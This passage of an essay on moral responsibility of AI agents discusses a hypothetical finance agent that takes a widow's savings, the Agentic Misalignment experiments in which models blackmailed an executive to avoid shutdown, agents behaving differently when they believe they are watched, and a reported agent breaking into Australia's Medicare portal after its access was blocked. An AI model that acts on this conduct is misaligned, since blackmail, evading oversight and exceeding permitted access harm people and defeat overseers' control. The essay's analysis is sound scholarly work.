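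Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's key premise is that such a person falls short because his good behaviour is fragile, whatever he feels while keeping the truce. If so, a system acts from a principle when it would follow that principle in a wide range of circumstances, including when breaking it would serve the system's other goals. They conclude that a system without feelings could in principle have general normative competence. They do not think today's systems have it, and they expect developers would have to build it deliberately.

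Researchers can test this more directly in an artificial agent than in a person. They could give copies of the finance agent thousands of temptations like those that separated the thieves, and independently vary whether the overseers are likely to check and whether a customer would suffer. Suppose the agent locks away savings in 5 per cent of runs when it has evidence that someone will check and in 90 per cent when it does not, and the rates are the same for a millionaire and the widow. It would then be responding to oversight and not to suffering. If the rate fell to 5 per cent whenever a customer would go cold, even with nobody checking, that would be evidence of the response that the idealised psychopath lacks.

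The test has a practical weakness, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge, because a sophisticated system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A more basic objection is that an agent can behave well reliably but for the wrong reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that watches an agent and blocks forbidden actions among the mechanisms that might secure a commitment. If the finance agent tried to take the widow's money every day and a filter always stopped it, her savings would be safe, but the agent would be no more honest than a burglar who is always stopped by locks. They could answer that the filter is part of the agent, as a conscience is part of a person. This is plausible only if the filter changes what the rest of the system tries to do. Researchers may be able to test whether it does by altering a model's internal activity and seeing how its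 behaviour changes, although Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say this science is still in its infancy.

### The facsimile problem

The agent's good answer to the daughter is much weaker evidence than tests like these, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. Models learn from writing that includes philosophy books, advice columns and published moral dilemmas, so a correct answer may reproduce something a person once wrote. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws a related distinction between moral performance, producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for the right reasons.

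The distinction matters in practice because an agent that has only learned acceptable answers may fail in a new situation. UAB, the university of one of Haas's co-authors, gives the example of relying on a model to decide who receives an organ transplant.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that existing tests mostly use ready-made scenarios that point out the moral features, and then check only the verdict. They propose testing five abilities instead: finding the relevant features, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Rather than asking whether it is wrong to lock away a pensioner's savings, a test along these lines might give the agent a page of her bank transactions, with a heating payment among them, and see whether it asks what she will live on.

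The facsimile problem resembles the doubt about psychopaths' fluent moral talk. Cleckley thought Frank could repeat the words without understanding them, and Levy compared psychopaths to an anthropologist who can report a community's morality without sharing it. Listeners are easy to mislead about both psychopaths and artificial agents. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to see a mind behind humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They do not think every such impression is mistaken.

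The parallel between psychopaths and language models fails in several ways. Someone who suspects a prisoner of faking remorse assumes the prisoner has real opinions and a motive for hiding them, such as early release. A language model may give approved answers because its developers trained it to, and there may be no other opinion behind them. The psychopath also has a life outside the test. He wants money and beer, and may be furious when somebody robs him, so he has some experience from which he could learn what it is to be wronged. But a model, unlike a prisoner, can be run a thousand times from the same starting point, with one detail of the story changed each time.

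The fact that a model learned its moral vocabulary from other people's words is weak evidence that it does not understand that vocabulary, because children learn theirs the same way. A child shows that she understands "that's mean" by applying it to kinds of meanness nobody has described to her, and by sometimes stopping herself from being mean. An artificial agent would have to do something similar to show that it understands.

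### Can it answer the widow's letter?

Suppose the widow sends the agent her letter demanding the money back. The agent can summarise it and draft a gracious apology. On Watson's and Darwall's theories it would also have to recognise her authority to make the demand, and hold itself to it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot hold themselves to anything:

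1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible for them.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither ability.
4. So they are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer that displays 22°C. The number has meaning only for the people who read it. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who misjudged the temperature would be mistaken.

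His title refers to the way language models produce text. They generate it one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At every step the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program then usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that, after the widow's letter, the probability of "refund" is 0.7 and the probability of "decline" is 0.3. In ten runs the agent will refuse about three times. Keshet argues that the random draw makes the refusals unpredictable but does not make them the agent's own choice.

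This is true of the random draw, but any response to the widow would come earlier, when the probabilities are calculated. If her letter raised the probability of "refund" from 0.1 to 0.7, we need to know why it had that effect. Brain cells also work partly by chance, and this does not show that people never deliberate. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, that behaving like a person does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. He may be right, but his third step then depends on a disputed theory of meaning, and the facts about sampling add little to that step.

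His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn by predicting human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The model's behaviour therefore reflects more than patterns in what people wrote, although this training does not give it commitments.

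Keshet is more persuasive about consistency. He notes that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. If the finance agent apologises to the widow on Monday and locks away another pensioner's savings on Tuesday, with no record of her letter, its apology did not commit it to anything. Developers can give agents a lasting memory, so this is a reason to doubt particular systems, not proof about all of them.

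If an agent kept its promises from one conversation to the next, that would be some evidence that it could understand a demand. It would also matter whose demands changed its behaviour. If the agent returned the money to the widow only when the finance company told it to, it would be recognising its overseers' authority and not hers. Training it to refund everyone who complains would not make it recognise her authority, because it would then also pay a stranger who copied her letter. An agent that recognised her standing would distinguish her from the stranger, and would give her claim some weight against its instructions.

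Even such an agent might not be accountable in every sense. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because the robot values nothing that the punishment takes away. Semler agrees that some responses would be pointless, such as praise intended to make the agent happy, but thinks the agent could still deserve praise. The widow's letter might therefore be a fitting response to an agent that nobody could meaningfully punish.

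### The paperclip maximiser

Attributionists such as Scanlon and Talbert would ask how little the widow counted in what the agent did, and would not require it to understand the letter. Véliz thinks that algorithms cannot show good or ill will because they are not sentient. Yet she quotes Arpaly, who defines ill will as responsiveness to sinister reasons and a lack of good will as responding too little to moral ones. Neither definition mentions feeling, so an agent that felt nothing could lack good will in this sense, provided it could respond to reasons at all.

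Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses the thought experiment of a paperclip maximiser, a highly intelligent artificial agent whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. It could predict human moral verdicts very accurately, because it would need to know when people might interfere. It would know that we call it wrong to melt down the widow's radiators for wire, but this would affect its plans only if somebody might stop it. For Yudkowsky, the maximiser acts on the answer to a different question, which is what will produce the most paperclips, and is not mistaken about what is right.

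The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Véliz cites the thesis to show that making an algorithm more intelligent would not make it a moral agent.

The maximiser resembles the amoralist if it understands why people treat the widow's suffering as a reason, but is closer to the idealised psychopath if it only predicts that they will. Talbert would presumably judge it as he judges the alien who breaks a man's arm, since it knows what it is doing to her and does it anyway. But the alien considers the man's pain and gives it no weight, whereas a program that ranks plans by the number of paperclips never considers whether the widow's cold house counts against a plan. As with Psychlops, we would be reading into its behaviour a judgement that her cold house does not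 count.

The transfers alone cannot show whether the finance agent held the widow in low regard. The evidence that it did would be stronger if it had represented her heating payment as a possible reason to stop and still put the fund first. If it never considered the payment, it was oblivious to her, and its overseers may be more to blame than it is.

### Stating a rule and breaking it

Real systems already produce correct statements of a rule and then break it. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on sixteen models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and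 Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they attempted it. With explicit instructions against this kind of conduct, the models attempted it less often but did not stop.

These rates do not show how often such models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the story to leave few other options and made the affair hard to miss. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. This recalls the psychopaths who behave well when someone is watching. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

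Conduct alone also does not show which reasons an agent recognised. Suppose two agents taking a test of hacking skills break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. One never considers who owns the computers, while the other recognises that the owners have not agreed to this but carries on, as the man next door did.

Written reasoning can help to separate these possibilities. A model's unprompted statement that an act is wrong is better evidence that it can find the relevant rule than a correct answer to a direct question would be. But it does not show that the model accepts the rule. An ordinary thief giving in to temptation might write "This is unethical, but I need to do it", and so might an amoralist or a model imitating either of them. Studies that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite have also found that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its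 action.

Researchers could investigate this by replacing the sentence about ethics with a neutral one and letting the model continue. If it attempted blackmail just as often, the sentence probably had little effect. If it attempted blackmail more often, the sentence had been holding it back somewhat, as an ordinary thief's conscience does even when he steals. This would still be weak evidence that the model accepts moral authority, because it might only have learned that characters who write such sentences tend to change their minds. The evidence would be stronger if the model also refrained when its reasoning never mentioned ethics, and tried to repair the harm after attempting blackmail.

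## Who answers when an artificial agent departs from its overseers' values

The finance agent that locked away the widow's £11,000 may have done exactly what its overseers wanted, since they had told it to bring money into a fund. Instructions do not carry moral authority just because overseers give them, so an agent can wrong someone by following them, and it is sometimes right to disobey.

| | The agent leaves her savings alone | The agent locks her savings away |
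|---|---|---|
| It follows its instructions | The company told it to get her consent, and she refused | The company told it to take whatever it could |
| It departs from its instructions | The company told it to take her savings, and it refused | The company told it to get her consent, and it did not ask |

If a company orders its artificial agent to take a woman's money, the company is to blame, whether or not the agent is too. If the agent refuses the order, there is no wrong to answer for, just as a farmer who hid a runaway slave needed no excuse. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the company tells the agent to ask her first and it takes the money anyway.

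### Refusing an order and resisting correction

An agent that disobeys whenever it thinks its orders are wrong will sometimes be mistaken. Developers therefore distinguish between refusing to act and resisting correction.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic itself, as a "conscientious objector" would. But Claude must not lie, sabotage its work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down, even if it is confident that it is right. Anthropic admits that resistance might occasionally be right, but still forbids it because nobody can yet check reliably whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust.

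OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's basic rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. A model should refuse an instruction that breaks a higher rule. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or policing other people's morals. So if the finance company ordered an agent to cheat the widow, Claude could rely on its own ethical judgement to refuse, while an OpenAI model would rely mainly on OpenAI's rules.

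Both developers would let an agent ask not to take part, as the conscientious objectors of 1916 did, but would not let it act secretly on its own convictions, as the dissenter next door did. These documents describe the developers' aims, and a model may not meet them.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

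1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft might choose badly, and compared them to parents whose children have left home. He thought it would also be unfair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft, because the officer did not control its choice, and pointless to blame the aircraft, because nobody can punish it. He concluded that armies should not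 use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for these deaths.

The first step sets too strict a standard. Suppose the finance agent ignores its instructions once in every 100,000 tasks, and the company gives it a million tasks a year. Nobody can predict which customers will suffer, but the company should expect about ten cases a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a year without one is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the company knew this rate and ran the agent anyway, its customers can blame it for risking their savings.

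On this reply, the people who built or released the system are at fault. That is less convincing if they tested the agent carefully and found nothing wrong. The fault may also be divided among several people. For example, an engineer may have skipped a test, a manager may have shortened the trial, and someone in customer service may have ignored an alert. Each would have been slightly careless, but none would have done anything as bad as robbing a widow.

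John Danaher, a legal scholar, has argued that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor may do something terrible whichever of them she chooses, and letting a machine decide could spare her that burden. This argument does not fit the widow's case, because leaving her savings alone would not have been a tragic choice. Danaher had warned in 2016 that people who want to punish someone but cannot find a proper target may turn on a scapegoat.

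### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, the law can make someone pay for harm without deciding who was at fault, as it often does with the owners of dangerous animals. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale from updates or machine learning under their control.

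The directive would do little for the widow, even if she lived in Dublin. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. She could claim if the cold put her in hospital, but she would have to rely on other law to recover the £11,000. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although national governments may remove this defence in some circumstances.

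Even if a victim got all her money back, she might still want someone to admit that they had wronged her. Strict liability does not require that admission, so it can provide compensation without settling who is to blame.

### Does the agent's excuse cover its overseers?

Suppose the agent is excused because it could not see the widow's suffering as a reason to stop. Its overseers might say they are no more to blame than the agent, since they did not choose the transfers and could not have stopped them in time.

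The law is sceptical of people who plead a loss of control that they helped to cause. Brink notes that under the Model Penal Code, threats do not excuse someone who is responsible for being exposed to them. In New York in 1955, Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone. The state's highest court held that this choice could make him guilty.

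The English courts were more lenient with a man called Hardie, who took some of his partner's Valium to calm down and then set fire to a wardrobe. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1984 because the jury should have considered whether taking the drug was itself reckless, given that people generally expect a sedative to make them calmer.

Overseers who release an agent after it has ignored its instructions in testing are like Decina. Those who had good reason to think that their training had made it safer are more like Hardie. In both cases, their responsibility depends on what they knew when they released it, since by the time of the transfers it may have been too late to intervene. The prosecution accused Decina of driving with culpable negligence, not of murder, which suggests that careless overseers are to blame for taking a risk rather than for theft.

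Decina created the danger and then lost control himself, whereas here the overseers created the danger and the agent did the harm. The agent could therefore have a complete excuse, because it did not choose its training, while its overseers have none. Even if the agent were fully responsible, that would not clear its overseers, just as a hired killer's guilt does not reduce the client's.

### Whom people blame

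Most people are not philosophers or judges, and they may blame artificial agents whether or not these arguments allow it. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 Americans recruited online. Each participant read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The researchers varied three things:

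- Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis knew about the pollution or did not.
- A dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

This gave twelve versions, and each participant read one. They rated on scales from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution and wanted it.

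Blame depended most on what Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4 per cent for the kind of agent he was. Participants judged the action equally wrong whoever did it, and mostly credited the robot with as much knowledge as the human. They seemed to mean this literally, since they did not prefer more cautious wording for the robot, such as that Jarvis "had information", when the researchers offered it.

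Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. In the illness case, they also blamed the robot less than the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may lead people to look for a human who is really responsible. They worry that if developers used people's blame to train robots, the robots might learn to prefer harmful outcomes.

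The evidence for this reversal is thin. About 43 people read each version, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it did not. The researchers did not ask how much blame the farming company deserved, which would have tested their explanation directly. Participants were told whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, but not whether he knew it was wrong or cared, so the study is weak evidence of how people would judge an artificial amoralist.

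### Laws for agents that may not care

In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch asked whether courts should punish AI systems for harm that would be a crime if a person had caused it, in cases where no person is guilty. They thought punishment could express society's condemnation and encourage developers to be careful. They did not think an AI's lack of a human mind ruled this out, since the law already punishes companies. But punishing AI would require large changes to the law, including some form of legal personhood, and they concluded that smaller changes would work better, such as naming in advance a person who will answer for each system.

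Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should build agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. They wanted to prevent what they called "AI henchmen", agents that break the law for their employers whenever they can get away with it. They would also give agents legal duties without making them persons with rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law without first finding a guilty human. However, the law permits a good deal of cruelty, so a law-following agent might still lock up the widow's savings if she had signed a form allowing the transfers without reading it.

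Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that if powerful agents have goals that conflict with ours, each side might have reason to attack first, with humans shutting agents down and agents trying to prevent it. The invented numbers below illustrate the argument. Each entry is what one side gains.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
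| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. Salib and Goldstein propose letting artificial agents own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides can gain from trade. If trade raises the value of peace to 7, neither side does better by attacking a peaceful partner. An agent with property would also have something to lose if it broke a contract or harmed someone.

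Trade does not guarantee peace, because an agent that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1) than by keeping the peace (0). An agent powerful enough to take everything might also gain more than 7 by doing so. But the proposal does not require the agent to accept moral authority, so even the idealised psychopath, who resisted every temptation that carried a likely penalty, would understand the bargain.

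### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to make the server run its commands. It then read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

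Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what people knew and when:

- **19 June, Australian time:** the agent breaks in.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff notice the email.
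- **15 September:** they confirm the weakness and take the site offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office learns of the breach.

A responsibility gap could exist only for the break-in itself, which a learning machine carried out. For at least 29 days afterward, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and chose not to tell the Australian government.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the agent as if it were a stubborn person, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (quoted in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*). But he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

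Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised, called the breaches accidental and accepted that the break-in should not have happened. He said OpenAI had delayed notification to establish the facts first, but had learned that it was better to notify people even with partial information. In Austin's terms, he offered an excuse for the break-in and withdrew a justification for the delay. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that the decision to notify was at their own discretion.

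In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh called for Australia to prosecute OpenAI, arguing that it could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Fellow computer scientist Dana McKay thought it disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, explained that a prosecution would be difficult because an agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge, even if they neither directed nor foresaw what it did.

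The police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an account on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to create a regulator and make AI companies report such incidents, with legislation due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another recommendation, to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Britain has had a similar offence since 2011 for companies whose associates pay bribes.

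Such an offence would avoid Hattie's difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI had taken too few precautions before June, not that anyone there meant to break into the portal. The prosecutor could point out that the agent that broke in was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that OpenAI had let it use the internet. She could not rely on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because it happened in July.
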